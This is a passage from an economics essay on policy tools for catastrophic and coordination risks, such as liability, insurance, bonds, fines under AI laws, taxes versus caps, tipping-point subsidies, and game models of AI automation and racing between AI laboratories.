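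The scheme also depends on lesser accidents having the same causes as the catastrophe. If the firm found a way to prevent only the lesser accidents, it would save $1 billion a year and the catastrophe would be just as likely. Weil would therefore make punitive damages largest where the same precautions reduce both risks. Courts would still have to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the ordinary damages. If a lesser accident did $20 million of harm, the extra $2 billion would be 100 times that amount. Unlike ordinary liability, the scheme can work even if the catastrophe would leave no survivors, because the firm pays beforehand, but it does nothing about a catastrophe that no lesser accident precedes.

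Governments can also require insurance. A firm insured against the full $1,000 billion would pay a premium of about $1 billion a year. If the insurer could see how careful the firm was, the premium would fall when the firm adopted the safety measure. Few firms would buy such a policy voluntarily, because 99 per cent of the premium would cover harm that they would never have to pay for. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to take care when the insurer can't observe it. His earlier paper gives the example of an electricity company worth $200 million that must insure a nuclear plant for $1 billion. Once insured, the company might skip inspections that it would have paid for when its own $200 million was at stake.

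For a large enough catastrophe, the insurer is judgement-proof too. An insurer with $50 billion expects to lose only $50 million a year on the policy, and competition could push the premium down towards that. If the catastrophe would leave nobody to make a claim, the insurer has no reason to charge for it. The government could set the premium itself, but that would again be a charge on risk, and the government would still have to measure the risk.

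A bond is money the firm deposits in advance and gets back if nothing goes wrong. It works well for a mine whose owner might vanish before cleaning up, because the clean-up costs less than the owner can deposit. A bond for the full $1,000 billion is impossible here, and Shavell's objection to minimum asset requirements applies to large bonds too. He describes a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who could easily pay for the expected damage.

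The government could instead keep the bond when it catches the firm breaking a safety rule. Suppose the rule requires the measure that prevents $500 million of expected harm a year, and inspectors catch one breach in five. Losing a $2.5 billion bond would then cost a careless firm $500 million a year on average, which is the right incentive and within the firm's means. This works even for a catastrophe that would leave no survivors, because the government can take the bond before one happens. But the rule must actually reduce the risk, and inspectors must be able to tell whether the firm is following it.

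Testing can make liability more effective. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study developers who don't know what harm their algorithms will do to others. They find that neither official approval nor compulsory testing is enough on its own. But when tests are cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome, even if developers can't pay for all the harm.

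Suppose, for example, that one design in 1,000 causes the catastrophe and the others are harmless. Without a test, the $10 billion firm expects a release to cost it $10 million in damages. If a perfect test shows that its design is the dangerous one, it expects to lose all $10 billion, and will cancel the release if it would have earned less than that. A weaker test might only raise the estimated risk from 0.1 to 10 per cent. The firm would then expect to pay $1 billion in damages for a release with an expected harm of $100 billion, and might well go ahead. If no court would survive the catastrophe, liability adds no deterrent even after a perfect test, and only the fear of losing their own lives and property would deter the firm's owners.

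### Fines and audits in current law

Current laws on catastrophic risk from AI mostly regulate conduct before any harm occurs. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual sales of €4 billion would therefore pay at most €120 million. If the safety measure cost €200 million a year, the developer would save money by neglecting it and paying the largest fine every year. The Commission can also order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, which may worry a profitable developer more than the fine.

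California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of that damage. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties could persuade a developer to publish a document, but they are far too small to persuade it to take an expensive precaution. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual outside audits.

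Audits raise the chance of catching a breach, which lowers the penalty needed to deter it. If neglecting the measure saves $200 million and inspectors catch one breach in five, the penalty has to be above $1 billion. If auditors catch four in five, it only has to be above $250 million. Better audits can therefore reduce the necessary penalty to an amount a firm can pay, though not to the $1 million in California.

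Somebody also has to pay for the expertise. Faivre and Cen point out that existing and proposed AI laws rely on a capacity for oversight that they don't fund. For 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works on AI testing. A tax on AI firms could fund much more, even if nobody knows enough to set it equal to the expected harm.

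## Choosing the form, size, length and timing of a larger remedy

California's law on frontier AI regulates what developers do instead of charging them for harm. A government that finds the ordinary tax too weak can use stricter rules or larger financial incentives. It can cap an activity, ban it, order everyone to switch on the same day, or offer payments large enough that some people switch and others then follow without being paid.

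### A tax or a cap

If an official knew exactly what it cost the soot factory to prevent each ton of soot, a $40 tax and a 40-ton cap would have the same effect. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two when the official has to guess. Suppose preventing each ton is equally likely to cost $20 more or $20 less than the official expected, and the official can't change the rule for some time.

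| Cost of preventing a ton | Best release | Release under the tax | Loss under the tax | Release under the cap | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 higher | 52 tons | 70 tons | $270 | 40 tons | $120 |
| $20 lower | 28 tons | 10 tons | $270 | 40 tons | $120 |

The best response to the surprise is to change the planned release by 12 tons, up or down. The factory changes it by 30 tons under the tax and not at all under the cap, so the cap comes closer to the best response.

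In Weitzman's formula, the tax's average advantage over the cap is σ²(c − b)/(2c²). σ² is the average squared error in the official's estimate of the cost of preventing another ton, c is how fast that cost rises with each ton prevented, and b is how fast the harm from another ton rises with each ton released. For the factory, σ² is 400, c is 2/3 and b is 1, so the formula gives −$150. The tax therefore does $150 worse than the cap, which matches the gap between the losses in the table. If every ton did $40 of harm, b would be zero and the tax would do $300 better than the cap, because the factory would always pay exactly for the harm it did.

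Uncertainty about the harm affects this comparison only if harm and cost tend to rise together. If they do, a tax lets the factory release the most soot just when soot is most harmful, which favours a cap. *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* gives a reason to expect something similar with climate change. A lasting improvement in technology makes emissions cheaper to cut and leaves less carbon to build up later, so the harm from another ton changes too. The paper therefore disputes the usual view among economists that a carbon tax is better than a cap.

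A cap is also better than a tax when harm rises steeply near a threshold. Suppose again that the factory's sixtieth ton of soot would poison the reservoir, at a cost of $10,000. Under the $40 tax, the factory releases 70 tons and poisons the reservoir whenever preventing soot costs more than expected. A $47 tax would always keep releases below 60 tons, but if prevention costs were low, the factory would stop releasing soot entirely. The average loss under this tax would be about $350, compared with $120 under the 40-ton cap.

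This is an argument against a flat-rate tax. Kaplow and Shavell proposed a tax rate that rises with emissions. The factory would then release 52 tons when costs were high and 28 when they were low, which is better than the result under either a flat tax or a cap. Weitzman saw no reason in principle to exclude such schedules, but he compared a single tax with a single cap because both are simple and familiar.

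The advantage of a cap also shrinks when the government can't cap the quantity that has the threshold. A climate threshold may depend on temperature, and nobody knows exactly how much warming a ton of emissions causes. Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, simulated carbon taxes and caps under more than 1,000 combinations of uncertain conditions. When damage grew with the square of warming, the best tax produced a gain of $138 billion and the best cap $20 billion. When damage rose steeply above 3°C, each produced a gain of more than $34 trillion, and the cap was ahead by about $600 billion, or less than 2 per cent. The cap's lead did not exceed 10 per cent in any case he tried.

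Pizer assumed that everyone knew the threshold was at 3°C. If they didn't, expected damage would rise more smoothly, and the case for a cap would be weaker still. The threshold mattered much more for the size of the best tax, raising it in 2060 from about $30 per ton of carbon to more than $500. His dollar totals depend on artificial assumptions, such as emissions falling sharply at no cost after 2060. But the comparison suggests that a government facing a possible catastrophe should worry first about whether its policy is strict enough.

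### Moving everyone at once

Weitzman thought setting quantities was better than setting prices when people's actions had to fit together. If a rescue needs a certain number of flights, offering a price per flight may bring too few or too many. A factory that runs short of one kind of ball bearing may lose far more than the price of the bearings, because everything that depends on them has to wait.

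Sweden coordinated a whole country in this way when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. In a 1955 referendum, 83 per cent of voters chose to stay on the left, but Sweden's neighbours drove on the right, and most Swedish cars were built for driving on that side. Parliament decided on the change in 1963, and the authorities spent four years preparing junctions, signs and buses. Just before five in the morning on Sunday 3 September 1967, the few vehicles allowed on the roads stopped, crossed to the other side and waited until five o'clock to drive on.

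The government didn't have to pay anyone to stay on the right, because from that morning a driver on the left would have met everybody else head-on. A charge set by measuring one driver's effect on the others would have favoured the left, just as such a charge favoured the worse side on the island. The order worked because everybody knew the date and could see that others would obey. But the government had to choose which side people would drive on, a choice that the price schemes of Sandholm and Sturm are meant to make unnecessary.

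A ban with a long notice period can coordinate people more gradually. Dhami and Zeppini (2024), in *Green Technology Adoption under Uncertainty, Increasing Returns, and Complex Adaptive Dynamics*, give the example of governments that promised to phase out incandescent bulbs and petrol engines before good alternatives existed, and say that firms then developed the alternatives quickly. But they don't compare these cases with countries or products without a ban, so some of that development might have happened anyway.

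A rule about equipment can also be easier to enforce than a price. Weitzman's example is an open-pit mine that pollutes nearby streams. An inspector can hardly measure what seeps into the ground, but can easily see whether the mine has installed the required equipment.

### How large a push, and how long

Millions of people can switch sides of the road in a morning, but they can't all replace their cars that quickly. *Green transitions* (van der Ploeg and Venables, 2025) studies a temporary push for changes that take time. In its main example, clean cars cost 10 per cent more to make than dirty ones, and each dirty car does climate damage worth 20 per cent of its cost, so the corrective tax is 20 per cent. People also copy each other, and their taste for clean cars grows as the clean share of all cars rises from 40 to 60 per cent.

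The table gives the share of clean cars at different taxes, calculated from the demand equation and numbers in the paper.

| Tax on dirty cars | Clean share if most cars are dirty at first | Clean share if most cars are clean at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 67% |
| 20% | 32% | 81% |
| 30% | 39% | 85% |
| 32% | 86% | 86% |

The corrective tax leaves the country with mostly dirty cars. At a tax of about 31 per cent, enough people buy clean cars for others to start copying them, and the country no longer settles on mostly dirty cars. The government can then lower the tax to 20 per cent, and four cars in five will still be clean. It shouldn't abolish the tax, because the remaining dirty cars still do harm. So only 11 of the 31 percentage points are temporary. The government could also keep the tax at 20 per cent throughout and subsidise clean cars by 9 per cent until the switch has happened.

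This version of the model leaves out the time it takes to replace cars. Suppose a tenth of all cars wear out each year, and buyers copy what they see on the road. Under the 20 per cent tax, the fleet then becomes mostly clean only if about 44 per cent of it is already clean. A larger temporary tax would get the fleet there sooner.

| Temporary tax | Years until the tax can return to 20% |
|---|---|
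| 32% | 35 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 100% | 3 |

Van der Ploeg and Venables assume that the cost of distorting people's choices grows with the square of the extra subsidy. If the same is true of the extra tax, the three-year push costs nearly four times as much as the 35-year one, and the eight-year push about 1.4 times as much. The eight-year push looks like the best of the three, since it avoids 27 years of mostly dirty cars for a moderate extra cost.

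Governments seldom know where the tipping point is. Suppose a switch is worth $100 million, and a push of size s costs s² million dollars, whether it works or not. If the government knows the tipping point is at 7, it should push that far and gain $51 million. If the tipping point is equally likely to be at 6 or 8, the government should push to 8 and gain $36 million. But if it is equally likely to be at 4 or 10, a push to 10 gains nothing after costs, while a push to 4 gains $34 million on average. The best push is therefore larger when there is a little uncertainty but much smaller when there is a lot, as van der Ploeg and Venables find in their own model.

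They suggest reducing the uncertainty by controlling quantities directly. Tipping depends on how many people own clean cars, so a rule that half of all new cars must be clean involves less guesswork than a tax. They also concede that there is little or no evidence so far that these effects are strong enough for small interventions to have outsized results. A government that wants to go beyond the corrective tax therefore has to show that its own case is an exception.

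### Taxes on pollution and subsidies for research

Past research also shapes what researchers work on next, as the car makers' patents showed. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), by Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous, models researchers choosing between improving clean technology and improving dirty technology. In the model, the more advanced field tends to attract more research.

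Their best policy combines a carbon tax, which deals with current pollution, with a subsidy that moves researchers into clean technology. A tax alone could do both, but it would have to be higher than the pollution justifies, and consumers would pay for that immediately. If clean and dirty products are close enough substitutes, the subsidy can be temporary, because researchers stay in the clean field once it is ahead. If they are poor substitutes, the government may have to intervene permanently.

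Francesco Lamperti, Mauro Napoletano and Andrea Roventini used the same framework to compare these policies with direct regulation in *Green Transitions and the Prevention of Environmental Disasters* (2020). They found that taxes and subsidies work only if the government introduces them early enough, whereas regulation works whenever it starts. In the lamp example, a $5 subsidy for lamp B can win over sailors only while A's lead is below 70, but a ban on lamp A works at any lead.

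But the ban doesn't make the change any cheaper. When A leads by 140, the first buyers forced to take B lose $14 each on average, a loss that a large enough subsidy would have covered. A subsidy that could grow with A's lead would also have no deadline. The finding is therefore strongest where voters or courts limit the size of a tax or subsidy. Dhami and Zeppini show that under such limits, even the largest permitted tax on the dirty technology may be too small to make firms switch.

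### When to start

Arthur warned that subsidies under increasing returns put policy on "a razor-edge". A government that wants to keep both road and rail freight in use might subsidize whichever has fallen behind. A small subsidy won't revive it, and a large one will drive out the other. To keep both, the government might have to reserve some freight for each.

If the government wants one side to win, it saves a lot of money by starting early. Suppose the port wants lamp B and sales are level. A payment of just over $2 is enough to persuade householders at first, and it can fall by 10 cents with each sale. B therefore gets its decisive lead of 20 for about $21, compared with the $1,290 that its inventor had to spend once A led by 140.

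Dhami and Zeppini recommend a falling subsidy of this kind, announced in advance and withdrawn once the clean technology has locked in. In their model, some firms are better suited to the clean technology, and the subsidy only has to keep those firms choosing it. If the technology costs $1,000 and gains $5 in value with each adoption, the subsidy can fall by half a percentage point each time. But each adoption of the dirty technology improves that technology too, which raises the necessary subsidy. When only 40 per cent of firms suit the clean technology, the necessary subsidy falls over time only if the clean technology gains more than one and a half times as much from each adoption as the dirty one does. Otherwise the necessary subsidy grows, and the declining subsidy the government promised will be too small.

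Delay raises the subsidy in the same way, and a poor country may not be able to afford even the first payment. Dhami and Zeppini propose an international fund for such countries. They also find that early luck affects the outcome. In one set of 20 simulations, each technology began with half the market and the clean one improved a third faster than the dirty one. The clean technology took the whole market in four runs, and the two still shared it in the other sixteen.

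Acting early costs less partly because nobody has yet invested much in either option, but for the same reason nobody has learned much about them. Arthur advised tilting the market at the outset where the government has "a clear favored outcome". He didn't advise choosing before anyone knows which option is better, and he warned that a technology's eventual returns can be hard to establish. His example in 1983 was the dispute over subsidies for solar energy. Solar panels have since become much cheaper, and van der Ploeg and Venables estimate that the cost of panels, wind turbines and batteries falls by 20 to 40 per cent each time their use doubles. But people who now cite solar power as a success for early subsidies are relying on knowledge that nobody had in 1983.

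A government that doesn't know which option to favour can pay to keep both available, which preserves option value. If lamp A reaches a lead of 20 sales, a subsidy of a few cents on each lamp B will keep the sailors buying it, though the subsidy has to grow by 10 cents with each further sale A gains. The subsidy is cheap at first, but splitting sales between two lamps slows improvement. If the lamps share 400 sales equally, each gains $20 from experience, while a single lamp would gain $40. The subsidy therefore makes sense only while people are still learning something that could change the choice.

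Arthur considered two other ways to encourage exploration. The state could let early users of a technology claim compensation from later ones, but later users could easily get round a narrow right to compensation, and a broad one would discourage others from exploring. It could also pay for work on promising but unpopular technologies, although exploring many of them would be expensive.

### What people do when a push ends

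Experiments give some idea of whether a new outcome will survive without support. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups of 14 to 16 people each choose a number from 1 to 7. Each round, players earned 60 cents plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while the others chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

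By the fourth round, the lowest number chosen was 1 in all seven groups. The researchers then removed the cost of choosing high numbers for several rounds, and nearly everybody chose 7. When they restored the cost, people chose low numbers again, so the temporary change had no lasting effect even though almost everyone had responded to it.

Jordi Brandts and David Cooper got a more encouraging result in *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006). Participants played employees of a firm in groups of four, and each chose how many hours of effort to put in, from 0 to 40. They received 200 points, lost 5 for each hour they worked and gained a bonus for each hour worked by whoever in the group worked least. With a bonus of 6, most groups sank to low effort, although each member would have earned 240 points if all four had worked 40 hours. When Brandts and Cooper raised the bonus to between 8 and 14,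 many groups recovered, and large rises worked no better than small ones. Once a group was working hard, cutting the bonus made little difference.

The smaller groups probably explain part of the contrast, since one cautious person can ruin the result for everyone and a group of 15 is more likely to include one. What players learned about each other may matter too. When high numbers were free, choosing 7 was safe whatever the others did, so players who chose it gave no evidence that they would take a risk later. With a bonus of 8 or 14, each employee still relied on the other three. If this explanation is right, the effect of a remedy that makes the new choice safe for everybody may not last after the remedy ends, unless it also leaves behind something useful, such as lamp makers' experience or a network of charging stations.

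Other experiments have tested how many people have to move first. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues had ten online groups of 20 to 30 people settle on a name for a face in a photograph. They then added people who insisted on a different name. The group generally switched to the new name if these newcomers made up more than about 25 per cent of it, but not if they made up less.

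The journalist George Monbiot, whom van der Ploeg and Venables quote, wrote in 2021 that mobilising "just 25% of the people" could flip attitudes towards the climate. The naming experiment is weak evidence for this because nobody in it cared which name won, whereas people do care what they drive and how they heat their homes. On the island, where the two sides of the road had different values, the edge of the basin was at about 45 per cent of drivers. The new name in the experiment was also no better than the old one, so a committed minority might move a group to a worse convention just as easily.

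In the experiments that James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler report in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021), players gradually came to prefer a new choice but paid a penalty when they failed to match others. A model that calculated the threshold for change from these payoffs correctly predicted 96 per cent of the time whether a group would abandon its old norm. Many groups kept a norm that had become harmful. Letting groups set the penalty themselves did not prevent this, because they set it too high. Most groups changed when the researchers helped them reach a shared understanding of the benefits. A government may therefore need a smaller push if it first makes sure people know what others would prefer.

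### How a push goes wrong

A government can easily stop too soon if it judges progress by sales, as with lamp B. With the 50 per cent tax on dirty cars, 61 per cent of the cars sold in the seventh year are clean, but the clean share of all cars is still just below the dividing line. If the government returns to the 20 per cent tax at that point, the fleet slowly becomes dirty again, though one more year of the higher tax would have been enough to prevent this.

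The government can also push people towards the wrong option, and the market won't reveal the mistake, because new buyers prefer whichever option has won. In the port, the government could lower this risk by rewarding any lamp that doesn't cause fires instead of naming lamp B. But van der Ploeg and Venables point out that different industries tip at different prices, so a push has to suit a particular technology and sector. Officials would then have to choose which technology to support, because a general reward may be too small to tip any industry.

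Specific subsidies also attract lobbying, both from firms that profit from the old technology and oppose the subsidy and from firms that profit from the new one and want to keep it. Van der Ploeg and Venables warn that lobbies often capture governments that support chosen technologies, and they recommend announcing in advance when the support will stop. The fleet example suggests ending support once clean cars reach a set share of the cars on the road. A fixed date is easier to defend against lobbyists, but support could then end a year too early.

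Finally, people may refuse to move because they expect the next government to reverse the policy. Suppose a clean car lasts ten years. It saves its owner $100 a year if the switch to clean cars succeeds, but costs an extra $300 a year if the switch fails and charging stations close. If the switch succeeds, the owner gains $1,000. If a new government abandons the policy after two years, the owner saves $200 and then pays an extra $2,400, a net loss of $2,200. A buyer who thinks the chance of reversal is above 31 per cent won't buy. A $500 subsidy raises that limit to 47 per cent, and only a subsidy above $2,200 would persuade a buyer who was sure of the reversal. Some economists would therefore give the policy to an independent body, much as governments let central banks set interest rates, so that elections don't put it in doubt.

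## Applying the checks to models of AI competition

When a firm replaces workers with AI, the workers have less to spend and other firms lose sales. Two 2026 papers model this external cost. In one, a corrective tax is enough to restore the best outcome, while in the other a government may also have to push firms out of a bad equilibrium.

### Firms that automate whatever others do

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models N competing firms that each decide how many tasks to automate with AI. Automating a task saves the firm money but takes away a worker's wage, w. The worker recovers a share η of that wage from a new job or benefits, and would have spent a share λ of the lost income on the firms' products. Each automated task therefore reduces the firms' combined sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

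Suppose there are seven firms with 100 tasks each. A task costs $100 in wages or $30 if AI does it, so automation saves $70. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their pay and would have spent half of the rest on these products, so ℓ is $35. Fitting AI into a firm's work gets harder as it goes on, and the cost rises by $1 with each task. (These are the proportions in one of the paper's own illustrations.)

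Each automated task reduces the seven firms' combined sales by $35. They share this loss equally, so the firm that automates the task loses only $5. It keeps automating until integrating another task would cost $65. If the firms decided together, they would count the full $35 and stop at 35 tasks each. The corrective tax equals the part of the loss that falls on the other six firms, ℓ(1 − 1/N), which is $30 a task.

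| For each firm | No automation | Without the tax | With a $30 tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 0 | 65 | 35 |
| Gain in profit, if the government refunds the tax as a fixed sum | $0 | $163 | $613 |
| Workers' income | $10,000 | $5,450 | $7,550 |

Both owners and workers do better with the tax. It works from any starting point because a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do. When rivals automate, the firm loses the same amount of sales whether or not it automates too. Automating 65 tasks is therefore a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others do. The firms' total profit also has only one peak, so they can't get stuck at a second outcome.

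The right rate depends on the market. With only two firms, the tax would be $17.50, because each would already bear half the loss. If displaced workers recovered all their pay, it would be zero. If AI also produced more per task than a worker, the tax would have to be higher, because each firm would automate partly to take customers from the others.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare a corrective tax with retraining, a basic income, a tax on profits, giving workers shares, and bargaining, and conclude that only the corrective tax can fix the problem. In their model, a rule limiting each firm to 35 automated tasks would do just as well, though a regulator would find such limits harder to set if firms differed.

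The tax also has to take effect before firms automate. Suppose the firms have already automated 65 tasks each and can't recover what they spent installing the AI. A firm facing the $30 tax now pays $60 for an automated task, still much less than $100 for a worker, so it rehires nobody. By then, not rehiring is efficient, since a worker would cost $70 more and bring back only $35 in sales. The same tax would have kept 30 of those jobs if it had come first.

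### Firms that keep workers if others do

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) studies local service firms, such as accountants or designers, that can use AI alongside a full team or in place of part of it. A full team earns more from each dollar in the local market, because people can tailor the work, check it and answer for it. But the firm has to pay the team even when business is slow, so keeping it is worthwhile only if the market is large enough. The size of the market depends on how many other firms still pay full teams.

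In the central case, automation removes 37.5 per cent of a team. If all firms keep their teams, a firm has a market of $261 for every $100 its full team costs. Each dollar of lost payroll shrinks the market by 61 cents, and a firm with a full team earns 15 cents more than an automated firm from every dollar in the market.

| For each $100 of full payroll | All firms keep their teams | All firms automate |
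|---|---|---|
| Market for each firm | $261.00 | $238.13 |
| Extra earnings from a full team | $39.15 | $35.72 |
| Extra wages for a full team | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Gain from having a full team | $1.65 | −$1.78 |

Firms that expect no change in the market keep their full teams if more than 51.9 per cent of firms do, and automate if fewer do. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which all firms keep full teams and one in which all automate. Customers and workers also benefit from full teams. Banerjee and Wang prove that whenever both equilibria exist, the one with full teams is better for the local economy.

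Two equilibria exist only if automation removes between 35.9 and 39.2 per cent of a team. Below that range, every firm would keep its team whatever the others did, and above it, every firm would automate. These limits assume that wages stay the same. If wages fall as firms automate, full teams become cheaper and the range shrinks. With the strongest wage response in the paper's calculations, the range starts at 37.9 per cent. The central case then falls below it and has only one equilibrium, in which every firm keeps its full team.

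The market size comes from American census figures for professional services, but the other numbers are rougher, and Banerjee and Wang call the exercise an illustration. Because the range is only 3.3 percentage points wide, the exercise is weak evidence that any real industry falls inside it.

They also distinguish the corrective price, which pays a firm for the benefit its payroll brings to others, from a "temporary bridge", an extra payment for cases where the first firm to rebuild its team would still lose money. A government that only wanted to change the equilibrium could skip the corrective price and pay firms slightly more than $1.78 for each $100 of full payroll until 51.9 per cent of them had full teams.

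That might be too early to stop the payment if firms look ahead. A firm that expects others to automate may automate first, even while the market is still large enough for a full team. Suppose firms can reconsider every five years on average, discount the future at 5 per cent a year and pay nothing to switch. By the paper's formula, the payment has to last until about 93 per cent of firms have full teams. Below that share, firms could start another wave of automation just because they expect others to automate.

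### Whether the bridge is needed

The paper doesn't state whether its central case needs a bridge on top of the corrective price, but we can check using its numbers. If every firm has automated and one rebuilds its team, that firm would lose $1.78. The additional $37.50 it would pay in wages would add $22.88 to the market, and the other firms would profit from this.

How much the other firms would profit depends on what automated firms earn from each dollar in the market, which the paper does not specify. An automated firm still pays $62.50 in wages and has a market of $238.13, so it must earn at least 26.2 cents per dollar to break even. At that rate, the other firms would gain $6.00. The corrective subsidy for the first firm is therefore at least that much, well above the $1.78 it would lose.

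Rebuilding the first team raises total welfare by at least $4.22, and each later team raises it by more. The gain is larger if wages fall as firms automate. So if automated firms at least break even, the ordinary corrective price removes the automated equilibrium in the central case without the bridge. The bridge would be needed only if automated firms earned less than 7.8 cents per dollar, which would cover less than a third of the wages they still paid.

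The corrective price may not be enough where local spending matters more. In the paper's high-feedback case, two equilibria exist if automation removes between 55.1 and 63.0 per cent of a team. Above about 60.6 per cent, the first firm might still lose under the corrective price. At 62 per cent, the firm would be $1.65 short if automated firms only just broke even and customers gained nothing beyond what they paid for. A bridge could then be worthwhile, but a government would first need to know that its economy was in this small part of the range.

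Other AI taxes would have to vary with something that builds up over time. In *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026), people who let AI think for them gradually lose the ability to check its work, and a long period without failures makes them feel safer while the danger grows. Meng proposes a tax on AI use that rises as unchecked reliance accumulates relative to people's own skills, much as the ideal tax for the lake varied with its phosphorus. This is a theory of how reliance might build up, and a government would have to measure both the reliance and the skills before it could set the tax.

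### Two laboratories

Similar questions arise when AI laboratories compete to develop more powerful systems. Suppose two laboratories each choose between careful and fast development. The table shows a laboratory's payoff for each combination of choices.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Fast | 3 | 2 |

If both laboratories are careful, neither wants to speed up, because it would get 3 instead of 4. If both are fast, neither wants to slow down alone, because it would get nothing. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, although both laboratories prefer the careful one.

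When both laboratories are fast, each gets 2. If one slowed down alone, it would get 0 and its rival would get 3, so each laboratory's speed reduces the other's payoff by 1. A corrective tax of 1 leaves a fast laboratory with 1, which is still more than it would get by slowing down alone, so both stay fast. Only a tax above 2 would end the race. The ordinary tax fails because the laboratories' total payoff falls from 4 to 3 when one slows down, and rises to 8 only if both do.

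The larger tax can be temporary, since neither laboratory wants to speed up again once both are careful. A charge based on the harm at the careful outcome, where speeding up would lower the rival's payoff by 4, would also end the race. But as on the island, the regulator would have to know beforehand which outcome was better. The laboratories could also end the race without a tax by agreeing to slow down on the same day.

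Now suppose a fast laboratory gets 5 instead of 3 when its rival is careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each laboratory prefers to be fast whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both were careful. When both are fast, each one's speed now lowers the other's payoff by 3, from 5 to 2. The ordinary corrective tax is therefore 3, which is more than the 2 that a laboratory would lose by slowing down, so the tax ends the race. But it has to be permanent, because without it each laboratory would speed up again to get 5 instead of 4.

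### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early formal model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Teams differ in ability, and each chooses how careful to be, though precautions slow it down. The team with the best combination of ability and speed wins, and the more careful the winner was, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Danger can rise with the number of teams and with how much they dislike a rival winning. It also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities.

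Suppose two teams know that one of them has a small lead in ability. The leader can take enough precautions to give its AI a 30 per cent chance of being safe and still beat a rival that takes none. If it took any more, the rival could overtake it. If each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, the leader stops at 30 per cent, leaving a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If each thought a rival's safe victory was half as good as its own, the chance that the leader's AI is safe could settle anywhere from 30 to 60 per cent, depending on how careful the leader expected the rival to be.

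A corrective tax does little at the 30 per cent outcome. If only the leader became more careful, it would lose to a team that takes no precautions. If only the rival did, nothing would change, because it would lose anyway. So a regulator who measures each team's effect separately would find no improvement to reward. A rule requiring every team to reach at least 75 per cent safety would let the leader take every precaution and still win.

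*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a related problem in a race between two players. When a player compares leading with following, a cost that both players suffer regardless of who moves first cancels out. Suppose leading is worth 30 and following is worth 5, but either way there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that costs each player 100. The expected cost of 10 reduces the value of leading to 20 and the value of following to −5. The difference is still 25, and would be even if the disaster were ten times as costly. The cost no longer cancels out if one player's AI is safer than the other's, which could happen if they spent different amounts on safety research.

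### When regulating a race helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models many developers who copy whichever behaviour has been more successful. Unsafe developers move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Whether regulation helps depends on how soon someone can win and how likely a disaster is.

Suppose that in a short race, where the prize is nearly all that matters, unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones. If their chance of disaster is below 33 per cent, developers as a group do better by taking the risk, so a rule against it makes them worse off. If it is above 78 per cent, safe behaviour tends to spread without any rule. Regulation helps only between these figures, where unsafe behaviour spreads even though developers would be better off if all were safe. In longer races, a government should even encourage more risk under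 some conditions.

These limits reflect only the developers' gains and losses. If a disaster also harmed other people, regulation would be worthwhile at much lower risks. Han and colleagues considered disasters that hit all the developers and found that their main conclusions still held.

Later work has turned this kind of race into an experimental game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one by Domingos and Han in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development always earns more in that round, but every unsafe choice raises the chance that the company loses everything at the end, including the prize. The race lasts nine rounds on average.

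*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out the equilibria for companies that are either always safe or always unsafe. If an always-unsafe company has less than a 51.5 per cent chance of losing everything, the only equilibrium is for both companies to be unsafe. Above 92.1 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. Between those thresholds, either outcome is an equilibrium.

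The paper's payoffs also show when a corrective tax would end the unsafe outcome. A safe company gets 59 against another safe company and 5.4 against an unsafe one. An unsafe company that doesn't lose everything gets 121.6 against a safe company and 68 against another unsafe one.

| Chance of losing everything | Equilibria without a tax | Loss to the first company that becomes safe | Gain to its rival, which sets the tax | Does the tax end the unsafe outcome? |
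|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Both unsafe | 35.4 | 32.2 | No |
| 60% | Both safe or both unsafe | 21.8 | 21.4 | No |
| 80% | Both safe or both unsafe | 8.2 | 10.7 | Yes |

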